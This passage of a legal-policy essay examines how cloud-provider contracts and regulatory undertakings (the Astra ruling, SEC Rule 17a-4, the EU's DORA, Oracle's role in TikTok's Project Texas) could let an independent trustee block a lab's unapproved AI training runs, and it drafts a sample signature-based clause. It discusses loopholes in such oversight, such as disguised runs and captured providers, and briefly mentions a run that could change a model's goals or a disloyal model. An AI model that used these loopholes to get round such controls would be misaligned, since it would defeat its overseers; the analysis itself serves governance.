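Outsiders have much weaker rights when a contract simply repeats duties from a federal statute. A US law caps the prices that drug companies may charge public hospitals and clinics for the poor. Companies must sign a standard government agreement to respect the caps if they want their drugs covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these clinics, sued nine companies for overcharging. The county admitted that the statute gave it no right to sue, but argued that it was a third-party beneficiary of the agreements.

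The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). The companies had not negotiated the agreements, which only recorded duties the statute already imposed. Suing on the agreements was therefore the same as suing on the statute, and Congress had left enforcement of the statute to a government agency. The law also barred the agency from disclosing the prices a clinic would need to detect an overcharge, and the Court reasoned that Congress would hardly have hidden that information if it wanted clinics to sue.

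The ruling could matter if Congress made cloud providers sign a standard promise to hold unapproved training jobs. Auditors or trustees probably couldn't enforce the promise unless the statute gave them a right to sue. The court did not decide whether an agency could expressly authorise such lawsuits in the agreement.

This ruling does not cover a contract that a lab and a provider negotiate themselves. California's memorandum with the OpenAI Foundation is also different, because it is a negotiated agreement with a state. But a member of the public would struggle to enforce that memorandum, because courts tend to require clear evidence before they let the public enforce a government's contracts.

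### A sample clause

The safety committee in the unapproved run is a poor choice of beneficiary because it is part of the lab and not a separate legal entity. The lab could instead name an independent trustee. The committee would still decide which runs to approve, and the trustee would hold the provider to those decisions. OpenAI could name its Foundation, which is already a separate legal entity.

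A short clause might read:

1. The Provider shall operate the software that starts Large Jobs. It shall not start or continue a Large Job without an Approval.
2. A Large Job is any job that uses more than 1,000 processors on the machines in Schedule A, which the Customer rents for training. An Approval is a document that identifies the job and bears the digital signatures of two members of the Customer's safety committee. Schedule B lists their signing keys.
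3. The Trustee is not a party to this agreement. The parties intend the Trustee to have the right to enforce this clause against the Provider, including by injunction, despite any other term that excludes third-party rights.
4. The Provider shall send the Trustee a daily list of Large Jobs and their Approvals, report any unapproved Large Job immediately, and let the Trustee's auditor inspect the job records.
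5. The parties shall not change, waive or end this clause or its schedules without the Trustee's written consent. Any later agreement between them for these machines shall include this clause. No instruction from the Customer excuses the Provider from following it.
6. The Customer shall pay for machines that stand idle because of this clause, and shall not claim against the Provider for holding a job that has no Approval.

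The trigger in the first paragraph is objective because the provider only counts processors and checks signatures against the keys in Schedule B. That schedule needs the same protection as the rest of the clause, because a chief executive who could replace the keys could approve any run.

### Whether the lab and the provider could amend it away

The fifth paragraph should prevent a simple amendment under both American and English law. The trustee should still write to both companies on the day they sign, at their request, to accept its rights. That letter would satisfy section 311 of the Restatement and section 2 of the English Act even if a court found the fifth paragraph defective.

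The lab could avoid the clause more easily by letting the contract expire than by amending it. The clause requires any replacement contract for the same machines to include it, but the lab could rent different machines from the same company or move to another provider. The EU's clauses deal with a similar problem by requiring a cloud provider to pass the same duties on to its subcontractors. A lab could promise the trustee to put the clause in all its training contracts, but the trustee could enforce that promise only against the lab.

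The chief executive might also try to replace the trustee with someone who would consent to deleting the clause, so the document that appoints the trustee should give the power to replace them to someone outside the chief executive's control. Companies that delete the EU's clauses risk breaking the law on data transfers, but no comparable law would penalise a lab and a provider for deleting this clause.

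### Whether a court would act in time

If the provider started the run anyway, the trustee would need an injunction quickly. Damages would be no use, since the trustee would have lost nothing. As in *Beswick*, this can help the claim, because courts are more willing to order performance when damages are inadequate. English courts are also particularly ready to enforce a promise not to do something, so the first paragraph forbids the provider to start a job instead of asking it to use its best efforts.

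Courts in both countries can issue a temporary order within days, sometimes hours. Cost may be a bigger obstacle than delay. An American court often requires the applicant to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong, and an English court usually requires a promise to pay them. For a very large cluster, those losses could reach tens of millions of dollars a day, far more than most trustees could afford. The sixth paragraph reduces the problem by requiring the lab to keep paying rent, so the provider loses little by stopping. The judge would still decide how much security to require.

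An order that arrives a week into a three-month training run would stop most of it. But labs often shape a model's behaviour in later stages, which can take far fewer processors and much less time. A run that changes a model's goals might finish before the hearing, or use fewer than 1,000 processors and never need an approval. The lab could lower the threshold, but then the committee might have to approve hundreds of routine experiments and would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

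### How the trustee would find out

The clinics in the *Astra* case couldn't see the prices they wanted to challenge, and the EU's clauses don't let individuals enforce the customer's right to audit the provider. Under the sample clause, the provider instead sends information directly to the trustee, so the trustee doesn't depend on the lab's executives. The daily list would show only each job's size, start time and approval, which should protect most of the lab's secrets.

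This works only if the provider can see the jobs, which it often can't when the lab runs its own scheduler. The first paragraph therefore requires the provider to run the software that starts large jobs. Labs may resist this, since an outside company would know more about their work and have another way to delay it.

The lab could also disguise one large run as many small ones, or train on machines it rents for serving customers. The provider might notice unusual network traffic between those machines but couldn't be sure what it meant. An engineer at the lab would be more likely to know, so the lab should tell its staff who the trustee is and how to reach it.

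A provider that had agreed to help the chief executive could leave the run off the daily list. The auditor could check for this by comparing the list with the scheduling software's records and the cluster's electricity use. This might happen after the run had finished, but it would make the omission much harder to hide.

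## Regulators with direct claims on a firm's cloud provider: the rules for finance

The trustee in the sample clause has rights against the provider only if the lab agrees to grant them, so a chief executive who dislikes the idea can refuse to sign. Financial regulators don't depend on the firm's goodwill, because they forbid it to outsource certain work unless the outside company has accepted the regulator's rights.

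### The promise a record-keeper makes to the SEC

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades shares and other securities for its customers or for itself. In the United States it must normally register with the SEC and keep records for fixed periods so that inspectors can check them. Many broker-dealers pay an outside company to hold these records. By the 1970s the SEC had found that it couldn't always get them when a firm or its record-keeper was in financial difficulty. For example, a record-keeper that hadn't been paid might refuse to hand them over.

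In 1977 the SEC responded by adding paragraph (i) to Rule 17a-4, its rule on how broker-dealers preserve records. Under that paragraph, any outside company that keeps the required records must file a signed undertaking with the SEC. *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the SEC release that amended the rule, contains the current wording. In the traditional version, the company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to surrender them promptly when the broker-dealer asks. It also promises to let the SEC's staff or designees examine the records at any time during business hours, and to give the SEC complete and current hard copies of whatever it asks for.

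This undertaking has no exception for objections by the broker-dealer. Even if the firm's chief executive told the record-keeper to turn an inspector away, the record-keeper's promise to the SEC to supply the copies would still apply.

### Why cloud providers refused to sign

The SEC proposed to modernise the rule in 2021. Companies and trade associations responded in letters that share the proposal's title, *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*. SIFMA (2021), the main trade association for American broker-dealers, reported that Microsoft and Amazon had refused to give the undertaking. Customers often encrypt their files, so the provider can't produce readable copies, and SIFMA argued that giving the provider access would weaken the customer's security. It also thought the undertaking unnecessary, because the firm and its officers would have to produce the records anyway.

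AWS asked the SEC to exclude companies that only supply cloud infrastructure. It said that customers decide what to store and who can see it, and that AWS generally doesn't know what the files contain. The Committee of Annuity Insurers (2022), which represents insurance companies, said that some providers were unwilling to accept the liability.

The SEC accepted that a cloud provider differs from a warehouse that stores paper records, but it refused to exclude providers from the rule because a company that owns the servers can block access to the records even if it can't read them. The SEC therefore wrote an alternative undertaking for cloud services and clarified in the rule that it covers companies that own and run the servers.

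A provider may give the alternative undertaking only if the broker-dealer has "independent access", meaning that the broker-dealer can open the records, show them to the SEC and produce copies without the provider's help. If the provider has to decrypt the files first, it must give the traditional undertaking.

The provider first acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer. It also acknowledges that the broker-dealer has said it is subject to SEC record-keeping rules, has independent access to the records, and consents to the provider carrying out the undertaking. The provider promises to "facilitate within its ability, and not impede or prevent" the SEC's examination, access, download or transfer of the records, as the law permits. It makes the same promise for a trustee appointed to wind up a failed broker-dealer.

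According to the SEC, "facilitate" means giving inspectors the technical support the customer would normally get. The provider doesn't have to print anything or break encryption.

### If the customer objects

AWS had suggested a much weaker promise. The SEC memo *Webex Meeting with AWS Representatives* (Fox, 2022) reproduces the company's draft. AWS would cooperate only if the broker-dealer confirmed its agreement in writing and gave the SEC the necessary logins and decryption keys, and only in line with the two companies' contract. To keep inspectors out, a broker-dealer could have withheld its agreement or its keys.

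The SEC left out these conditions. Under its rule, the broker-dealer consents in advance, for example in the service contract, and the undertaking records this. The rule doesn't expressly cover a broker-dealer that later withdraws its consent, but nothing in the undertaking releases the provider in that case, so I read it as still barring the provider from obstructing the SEC. The advance consent also protects the provider, because a broker-dealer that sued it for cooperating would be suing over something it had agreed to.

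The words "within its ability" still leave a large gap. If the broker-dealer has encrypted its records and won't hand over the key, the provider can give the SEC only unreadable files. The SEC would then have to pursue the broker-dealer, which has its own duty to produce the records.

Paragraph (f) of the rule used to cover this situation better. It required a broker-dealer that kept electronic records to appoint an independent third party that could download them if the firm failed to. The SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the firm. FINRA, the industry body that inspects most broker-dealers, objected that it relied on the third party when a firm refused to hand over records during an investigation.

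The SEC compromised by letting each firm choose either the third party or an executive. It recognised that a single executive might be "unable or unwilling" to obtain the records. It considered requiring a second executive at all times, but instead let the designated executive name up to two deputies, who must report to that executive. This would be a bad model for the unapproved run, because the chief executive is the one refusing to cooperate and the deputies would be the chief executive's own staff.

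### Why the SEC needs no contract with the broker-dealer

The SEC doesn't have to qualify as a third-party beneficiary, because the provider makes its promise directly to the SEC. The duty to file comes from a rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so the broker-dealer and the provider can't remove it by amending their contract.

In a 2018 letter to FINRA, *Third-Party Recordkeeping Services under Rule 17a-4*, the SEC's staff applied this principle to contracts that let a record-keeper delete a customer's files, typically for non-payment. They explained that such terms are inconsistent with the rule. If the record-keeper deletes records that the rule protects, the broker-dealer has broken the rule, and the record-keeper may be liable for causing or aiding the violation.

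Paragraph (i) sets no separate penalty for a provider that breaks its undertaking, and the SEC doesn't license cloud companies. The SEC has the most power over the broker-dealer, which must get the provider to sign the undertaking and can be fined or suspended. A provider can refuse to sign, but then it can't lawfully hold any broker-dealer's required records.

This pressure seems to have worked. According to AWS's *SEC Rules 17a-4 and 18a-6*, a customer can now accept a standard addendum online, and AWS then files the undertaking directly with the SEC. But AWS agreed to a weaker undertaking than the one the SEC had asked of record-keepers since 1977.

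The paperwork costs little. The SEC expected five cloud providers to sign a total of 510 undertakings, covering 500 broker-dealers and 10 dealers in certain derivatives. At one hour per undertaking, it estimated a one-time cost of $253,470 for the providers and the same amount for their customers. It acknowledged that providers might pass their share on, but considered access to the records essential for protecting investors.

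### What the EU requires in a bank's cloud contract

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) aims to keep banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies running when their technology fails. It has applied since January 2025. Under the relevant articles, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a financial firm remains fully responsible for following the law when it uses outside technology services.

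Article 30 lists terms that a financial firm must put in its contracts with technology providers. Every contract must oblige the provider to cooperate fully with the firm's regulators and with the authorities that would wind up the firm if it failed. The contract must also ensure that the firm can recover its data if the provider becomes insolvent or the contract ends.

If the service supports a critical or important function, such as a bank's payment system, the contract must also give the firm and its regulator unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit. They may copy relevant documents on site, and no other term in the contract may limit these rights in practice. The provider must help with inspections and keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

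Article 30 requires the financial firm to obtain these terms. The provider's obligation comes from the contract it signs, so this route is less direct than a promise filed with the SEC.

### Direct oversight of the largest providers

DORA also gives European regulators some powers over providers themselves. On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated the first providers as critical to the financial sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. The list has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). PwC Legal lists European subsidiaries of these three, such as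 Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, as the designated entities.

Each critical provider has one of the three authorities as its Lead Overseer. The Lead Overseer can demand documents, question staff, inspect data centres, and seal premises or records for as long as an inspection requires. If a provider still hasn't complied after at least 30 days, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover. The penalty can run for up to six months, so the maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover.

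The Lead Overseer can also recommend changes to a provider's security, its contract terms or its use of subcontractors. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The daily penalties don't apply if it refuses, but the Lead Overseer can make the refusal public.

According to the text reprinted in Advisera's *Article 42*, national regulators can then, as a last resort, require financial firms to "temporarily suspend, either in part or completely" their use of a critical provider's service until the provider has dealt with the risks. If necessary, they can make the firms end their contracts. The decision binds the firm, which has to move its work elsewhere, and affects the provider only through lost business.

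| Power | Who uses it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking under Rule 17a-4(i) | The SEC and its designees | The provider that files it |
| Access, audit and cooperation terms under Article 30 of DORA | The financial firm and its regulators | The firm must obtain the terms; the contract then binds the provider |
| Information requests and inspections under DORA | The Lead Overseer | The critical provider |
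| Recommendations under DORA | The Lead Overseer | Nobody, though the provider must respond |
| Suspension under Article 42 of DORA | National regulators | The financial firm |

### Making the provider's consent a condition of the licence

Rule 17a-4 and Article 30 use the same basic method. A financial firm needs permission to operate, and the regulator lets it do regulated work on a provider's machines only if the provider accepts the regulator's rights. The provider can refuse, but it then loses financial firms as customers for that work.

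These requirements still apply when a firm changes cloud providers, unlike the trustee's clause. A broker-dealer needs an undertaking from the new provider, and a European bank needs the Article 30 terms in every new contract. It is also illegal for the firm and the provider to agree to delete the terms.

### Can any of these powers stop a particular job?

Suppose a bank's chief executive orders a computing job that the bank's risk committee has forbidden, and the regulator wants the cloud provider to stop the job.

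The SEC's undertaking would not help an overseer stop an unapproved run, even if the bank were also a broker-dealer, because it covers only records. The overseer would need the provider to use its control of the servers, and the SEC wrote the undertaking to prevent a provider from using that control to lock people out.

Article 30 lets the regulator inspect the provider's systems, and inspectors might find evidence of the job, but the article doesn't give them the right to halt it. The Lead Overseer can recommend changes to the provider's service but can't order them, and DORA requires it to minimise disruption to the provider's customers outside finance.

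The suspension power comes closest, since a partial suspension could cover the service the job runs on. But it applies to risks that the Lead Overseer has identified at the provider, and a bank breaking its own policy is not such a risk. A three-month training run could also finish before a regulator considered suspension, because the provider gets 30 days to comment before the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation and 60 days to respond afterwards. A bank's regulator can often act faster by ordering the bank itself to stop an activity, but that order wouldn't bind the provider, even if the chief executive ignored it.

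UK regulators have a stronger power. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers to the financial sector, and lets regulators direct those suppliers to do something or refrain from doing it. That wording seems broad enough to cover a single task for one bank. However, Parliament created the power to protect the financial system from supplier failures, so a regulator that used it to enforce one bank's internal policy would probably be challenged in court.

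### What the same rule would look like for AI training

A regulator could adapt the SEC's method only if a legislature had first given it authority over AI labs, as Congress gave the SEC authority over broker-dealers' records. A later section covers what governments can already order under AI law. With that authority, the rule might read:

1. A registered lab shall not carry out a large training run on computers that another company owns or operates, including an affiliate, unless that company has filed the undertaking below with the regulator.
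2. "We acknowledge that [lab] must have large training runs approved under its training policy, and that it has consented to this undertaking. We will not start or continue such a run without an approval signed by the committee named in the policy. We will stop a run promptly if the regulator notifies us that its approval is missing or invalid. We will keep records of these runs and let the regulator examine them. No later instruction from [lab] releases us from this undertaking."

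The first paragraph and the advance consent follow the SEC's model. The promise to stop a run and the last sentence are new. The last sentence settles the question of withdrawn consent, which the SEC left open. In the unapproved run, the provider would have to refuse the chief executive's order because the committee had not signed. If the lab sued, the provider could cite the lab's own consent and the rule.

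The regulator could order a stop only if an approval was missing or invalid. This limit partly answers the Foundation for American Innovation's warning that an agency might threaten to stop legitimate runs to pressure a lab. The regulator could still dispute whether a signature was valid, so the lab would need a quick way to appeal.

The rule would also need a counterpart to the SEC's test of independent access, requiring that the provider be able to stop one training job without the lab's help. A provider that had handed over a whole cluster running the lab's own scheduler would fail this test and couldn't honestly sign.

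The objections that cloud companies raised in 2021 would also apply here, though to different degrees. The security objection is weaker, because a provider can hold a job without reading the model or the training data. Liability would be a greater concern, since stopping the wrong run could cost far more than showing an inspector the wrong file. The rule should therefore protect a provider that acts on the regulator's notice in good faith. Compliance would also cost more than an hour of paperwork per customer, because the provider would have to run software that checks approvals and someone would have to pay for idle machines.

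Providers might refuse to sign the training version of the undertaking, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the traditional one. If every large provider refused, the regulator would have to weaken it or leave the labs without rented computers. But refusing would be expensive for a provider that gets much of its revenue from one lab. Broker-dealers' records are a small part of a cloud company's business, while a leading lab can supply a third of its provider's revenue, as Anthropic seems to do for SpaceX.

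The rule's reach also depends on where the computers are and who owns them. Inspectors under DORA can visit a data centre outside the EU only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object, and an AI regulator would probably face similar limits abroad. It could still forbid a lab under its authority to use a foreign provider that hadn't signed the undertaking. If the rule covered affiliates, as the SEC's does, a lab couldn't avoid it by putting its data centres in a sister company, although the same chief executive might control both. A lab that trains on its own computers has no provider to sign the undertaking, so the regulator would have to rely on its power over the lab.

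## A cloud host answerable to the government: Oracle and TikTok

The financial rules give regulators access to a provider's systems, but they don't require the provider to inspect or block a customer's software. The US government negotiated an arrangement that would have required both for TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok would have paid Oracle, an American cloud company, while Oracle checked TikTok's code and held ByteDance to agreed limits.

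The two sides never signed the agreement, but a draft dated 23 August 2022 became public in the *Joint Appendix* filed with the US Supreme Court in *TikTok v. Garland*. The draft is the closest precedent for a cloud provider that could refuse its customer's software on someone else's behalf.

The negotiations came out of a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The agencies feared that China's government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence the videos they saw. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's US business. TikTok hoped to avoid a sale through a plan it called Project Texas. Perault and Sacks (2023) described the plan in *Project Texas* after attending a private TikTok briefing. TikTok had helped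 fund the research centre that Perault directed.

### Who chose Oracle and who paid it

The draft named Oracle as the "Trusted Technology Provider" (clause 1.37). Oracle would work under a services contract with the TikTok companies. The agencies monitoring the deal could review the contract before anyone signed it, and it could go ahead if they raised no objection within 45 days (clause 8.2(1)).

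TikTok's side had to pay Oracle industry-standard rates, and Oracle had to warn the agencies if it thought the payment was too low for it to do the job (clause 8.2(7)). ByteDance kept some influence over the price, because changes to Oracle's fees, service levels or liability needed the consent of its subsidiary TikTok Inc. (clause 3.11(1)(ii)).

However, ByteDance could not dismiss Oracle. The TikTok companies could only ask the agencies to remove Oracle, with evidence that it had broken important terms of its contract, while the agencies could order a replacement at their own discretion (clause 8.2(6)). Clause 8.1 also barred ByteDance from holding a stake in Oracle, and Oracle from acquiring shares or governance rights in the TikTok companies.

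Oracle was not a party to the draft. Where the draft required TikTok to "ensure" that Oracle did something, clause 8.3 required TikTok to enforce that duty through the services contract. Oracle would also accept oversight and audits by the agencies in that contract (clause 8.2(4)). The EU similarly puts a regulator's rights into a bank's cloud contract, but the American agencies could also direct TikTok to amend the services contract (clause 8.2(5)).

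### Reading, building and signing the code

Programmers write source code, which software then converts into the program that runs on a phone or server. An inspector who only reads the source code can't be sure that the company releases a program built from it. The plan therefore gave Oracle control of the later steps as well.

ByteDance had to show Oracle and a separate inspector all its current and future source code for the US app, at secure sites called transparency centres (clause 9.2). Oracle would then build the app itself and deliver it to the app stores, according to CyberScoop's *Inside TikTok’s proposal to address US national security concerns*. Perault and Sacks reported that Oracle would digitally sign code that passed inspection, and that software without the signature could not run.

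The inspection covered TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which selects videos for each user. Clause 1.24 defined the algorithm to include its "statistical weights and parameters", the numbers a machine-learning system learns in training. If Oracle found a problem in the algorithm, TikTok's US security subsidiary had to fix it (clause 2.4(5)).

Oracle would also control where data went. The US platform had to run in Oracle's American cloud, except for servers that deliver videos from near viewers (clauses 8.4 and 8.5). Gateways run by Oracle would let out only the kinds of data CFIUS had approved, such as a public video or a message to someone abroad. If TikTok used its own delivery servers, Oracle had to be able to block their unauthorised connections to ByteDance's systems and report them within a day (clause 8.5(2)(ii)). But the software on those servers could be installed while Oracle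 was still reviewing it, so a fault might go live before anyone noticed.

The draft's definition of source code excluded anything the security subsidiary wrote (clause 1.28). That was reasonable when the government was mainly worried about ByteDance. In the unapproved run, the equivalent exception would cover the lab's own engineers, who are carrying out the chief executive's order.

### The security committee

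The security subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would handle Americans' data and other sensitive work. ByteDance would still own it through TikTok Inc., but clause 2.7 barred ByteDance from trying to influence the subsidiary's operations or leadership except where the agreement allowed.

Three "security directors" would make up the subsidiary's entire board. They would have to be US citizens living in the country, with no past or present ties to ByteDance (clause 3.1). TikTok would nominate them, and the agencies could reject its nominees (clause 3.2). The directors would owe duties only to the agencies and the subsidiary, and would have to put US national security first, as the agencies defined it (clause 3.6).

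The same directors would form a security committee with "full and sole authority" over data security, cybersecurity and national security at the subsidiary. The companies could not abolish the committee or change its powers without the agencies' written consent (clause 3.7). Removing a director would require 20 days' notice, written reasons and the agencies' agreement (clause 3.10). By comparison, OpenAI only has to notify California's attorney general of a material change to its safety committee's authority.

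The subsidiary would also become a party to Oracle's services contract, so an instruction from the subsidiary's security committee would come from an Oracle customer, unlike one from OpenAI's safety committee.

### What the agencies could order

Besides replacing Oracle and rewriting its contract, the agencies could have a security director removed within two days if they decided the director had seriously failed in their duties (clause 3.10(2)). They could also order a temporary stop, which TikTok described in its 2024 court petition as a "shut-down option" that let the government suspend the US platform if TikTok broke certain obligations. Oracle would have been well placed to carry out such an order because the platform ran on its machines.

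Oracle could communicate directly with the government. According to Perault and Sacks, it had to report any sign of a critical security threat within one day to the security subsidiary, CFIUS and an independent monitor. If Oracle and TikTok disagreed about the security of data or code, Oracle could ask the monitor and the agencies for their views (clause 8.2(4)).

Suppose ByteDance had told Oracle to release an update immediately, but Oracle suspected that it contained a hidden flaw. Clause 8.2(4) set no deadline for resolving the dispute and didn't determine whose view would prevail. But the update could not run without Oracle's signature, so Oracle could withhold it while consulting the agencies, and ByteDance could not replace Oracle with a more compliant company. Under this plan the customer wasn't entitled to run the update until Oracle had approved it, whereas under an ordinary cloud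 contract a provider with doubts has to interrupt service that the customer is entitled to.

### Why the government rejected the plan

TikTok began carrying out parts of the plan before it had an agreement. It set up the security subsidiary in July 2022, and Oracle started an initial review of the code that August. Perault and Sacks reported TikTok's estimate that the subsidiary would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. TikTok later told the courts that it had spent more than $2 billion. By TikTok's account, the government stopped holding serious negotiations after August 2022 and insisted on a sale in March 2023.

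The size of the code was one reason. According to government evidence in the court record, it ran to about two billion lines, and Oracle expected a review to take three years. TikTok's programmers would also keep changing the code during that time. Klon Kitchen, a technology expert at the American Enterprise Institute, asked CyberScoop how anyone could assess the reliability of a recommendation algorithm that was "always changing by definition". Pellaeon Lin of Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital surveillance, thought engineers could still find ways around Oracle's gateways.

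The government also objected that ByteDance would keep too much influence. Some American data would still reach China under the agreement, and ByteDance would continue developing much of the software. TikTok itself described the American and global apps as "highly integrated". The government doubted that ByteDance would comply in good faith and thought its own resources were too limited to catch violations.

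TikTok replied that the government had misunderstood its systems. It said that the recommendation algorithm for American users was already in Oracle's cloud, and that staff in the United States made the moderation decisions that affected those users. It also argued that the shut-down option gave ByteDance a strong reason to comply.

That option would have helped against a detected violation but much less against one hidden in two billion lines of code, so the government's objection seems reasonable even if TikTok was right about where its systems were. The three-year estimate is less damaging than it sounds, though, because after the first review Oracle would mostly have needed to examine changes.

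### What the courts decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok and ByteDance challenged the law under the First Amendment, arguing in part that the draft agreement would have protected national security without a ban.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law on 6 December 2024. It accepted the government's judgement that officials could neither trust ByteDance nor monitor it well enough, and declined to replace that judgement with its own view of the agreement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data. It held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive option, so the possibility of an agreement did not make the law invalid.

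The judges didn't have to decide whether Oracle would have done its job or whether the agencies could have enforced the clauses. The rulings therefore provide little evidence about whether a similar contract would work with a company the government trusted more.

### The joint venture of January 2026

Trump, by then president again, repeatedly postponed enforcement of the ban. In September 2025 he approved a plan to move TikTok's US operations into a new company with mostly American owners. Oracle would oversee the algorithm and security, according to the Associated Press article *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025).

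The new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, started work in January 2026. In its launch statement, it listed three managing investors with 15 percent each: Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold another 30.1 percent, according to a deal memo that Fortune (2025) described.

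Outlook Business' *TikTok Splits US Operations, Is ByteDance Losing Control?* reported that ByteDance leases a version of its algorithm to the venture. The venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States.

The venture grew out of Project Texas and kept Oracle as host, but Fortune (2026) identified ownership as the key difference between the two. The change in ownership affected both Oracle and ByteDance.

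| | Draft agreement of 2022 | Joint venture of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's stake in the US security company | 100 percent, through TikTok Inc. | 19.9 percent |
| Oracle's stake | None allowed | 15 percent, with an Oracle executive on the board |
| Security committee | Three outside directors whom the agencies could reject | An independent chair and an MGX executive |
| Code review | Oracle and a separate inspector | The venture, with help from Oracle as "Trusted Security Partner" |

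The launch statement doesn't mention any government power to reject directors or to protect Oracle from dismissal. It promises audits by outside cybersecurity experts. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that Oracle would audit the venture's compliance with agreed "national security terms". The venture has not published those terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle may still block an update on its own.

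### Can an owner be an independent enforcer?

Oracle is now paid to host the venture's app, checks the app's security, and gains if the business becomes more valuable. Reporting a serious violation could hurt it as both a supplier and an investor. Clause 8.1 of the 2022 draft would have prevented this conflict by forbidding Oracle from taking a stake.

Owning shares may make an enforcer more effective. Oracle has a seat on the board, so it may learn of a problem earlier than an outside contractor would. It also has reason to resist ByteDance, because secret Chinese influence could bring back the threat of a ban and destroy the value of its investment. A contractor whose fees didn't depend on the outcome might be less attentive.

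This argument works only if ByteDance is the likely wrongdoer. If the venture's own managers or its other main investors wanted to misuse the algorithm, Oracle would have to act against its business partners. After a violation, the threat of a ban also gives an owner a reason to fix the problem quietly instead of reporting it.

AI labs have the same problem. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power. If an unapproved training run produced a more profitable model, Microsoft would share in the profit. Such a provider has less room to favour its investment when checking for a signature than when judging security, but it could still overlook a missing signature. An overseer would therefore still need the trustee's rights in the sample clause.

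### How the arrangement worked in 2026

There appear to be no public reports of Oracle rejecting an update or accusing the venture of a violation. The venture may have complied, or Oracle may have resolved problems privately or failed to find them.

The government has accepted the venture's assurances. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a July opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices did not cover the new version. It relied heavily on a March letter in which the venture's own general counsel described the venture as independent of ByteDance and said it was retraining the algorithm. The opinion doesn't cite an inspection by Oracle. It also argued that an informed person would probably say that Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX "owned" the venture, which makes it harder to describe Oracle as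 an outside inspector. The White House budget office lifted the ban in August and informed federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

Investors in TikTok's competitors gave a very different account in court. They sued the government on 5 March, claiming that the deal broke the 2024 law, which requires a sale to end any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, their lawyer, Ballou (2026), asked to add a former TikTok employee who alleged that the two companies still had a deep working relationship. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. Both these allegations and the assurances on the other side came from interested parties.

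### What an AI lab could copy

The most useful feature of the 2022 draft is that software stayed off by default until the right signature arrived, so nobody had to win a dispute before it ran in order to stop it. The sample clause for a trustee applies the same default to large training jobs.

Oracle had to decide whether code was safe before signing it, which led to the three-year estimate. Under the sample clause, the safety committee makes that judgement and the provider only checks signatures, which takes seconds.

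The draft also required TikTok to use Oracle's cloud and barred it from replacing Oracle without the agencies' consent. A similar term could keep a lab's chief executive from simply changing providers. The lab would promise its overseer to train large models only with listed providers and not to drop one without permission. Each provider would have to sign the same terms, and the promise would also have to cover any computers the lab owned.

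The protections for the security committee would transfer fairly well to a lab's safety committee. Removing a member could require an outside body's approval, and members' pay could be fixed for their whole term. But their main duty should be to uphold the training policy. Clause 3.6 required the security directors to follow the government's view of national security, and a similar duty at a lab would give the executive branch considerable influence over how the lab trained its models.

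Prevention matters more for AI than it did for TikTok. TikTok could replace a bad update with the previous version, although it couldn't recover leaked data. A lab can delete a disloyal model, but someone may have already copied it or used it to help train another. An agreement that let the provider review a training run in progress, as the draft allowed for the software on some delivery servers, would therefore offer weaker protection.

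### Leverage from the power to ban

ByteDance considered these terms because the US government could force it to sell TikTok or leave a market of about 170 million users. CFIUS's authority depends on foreign investment, so it could not put similar pressure on an American lab merely because the lab's chief executive might break a training policy. Such a lab would have to adopt the terms voluntarily.

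The 2024 law put pressure directly on the provider. The Office of Legal Counsel explained that the law prohibited companies from providing certain services, including hosting, to distribute, maintain or update the banned app. Penalties could reach up to $5,000 per American user, or about $850 billion for 170 million users. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January 2025, hours before the ban took effect.

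TikTok returned the next day, after Trump promised that the companies serving it would not face penalties. His attorney general later sent letters to Apple, Google and Oracle about their continued business with TikTok. Rozenshtein (2025) argued in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the legal theory in those letters would let a president nullify a law passed by Congress. The companies kept serving TikTok while the ban was still law.

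A law that binds a cloud provider can therefore fail if one official decides whether to enforce it. A signature requirement for AI training could fail in the same way if a lab's chief executive persuaded a friendly administration to ignore a missing signature. An agreement could reduce that risk by giving a trustee its own right to enforce the requirement, a right the government could not waive for the trustee.

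## What governments can order under AI law: the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government got two AI models shut down worldwide by sending a single letter to Anthropic, which made them, apparently without giving any cloud provider an order. The TikTok ban, by contrast, worked by threatening the companies that hosted the app.

### The order of 12 June

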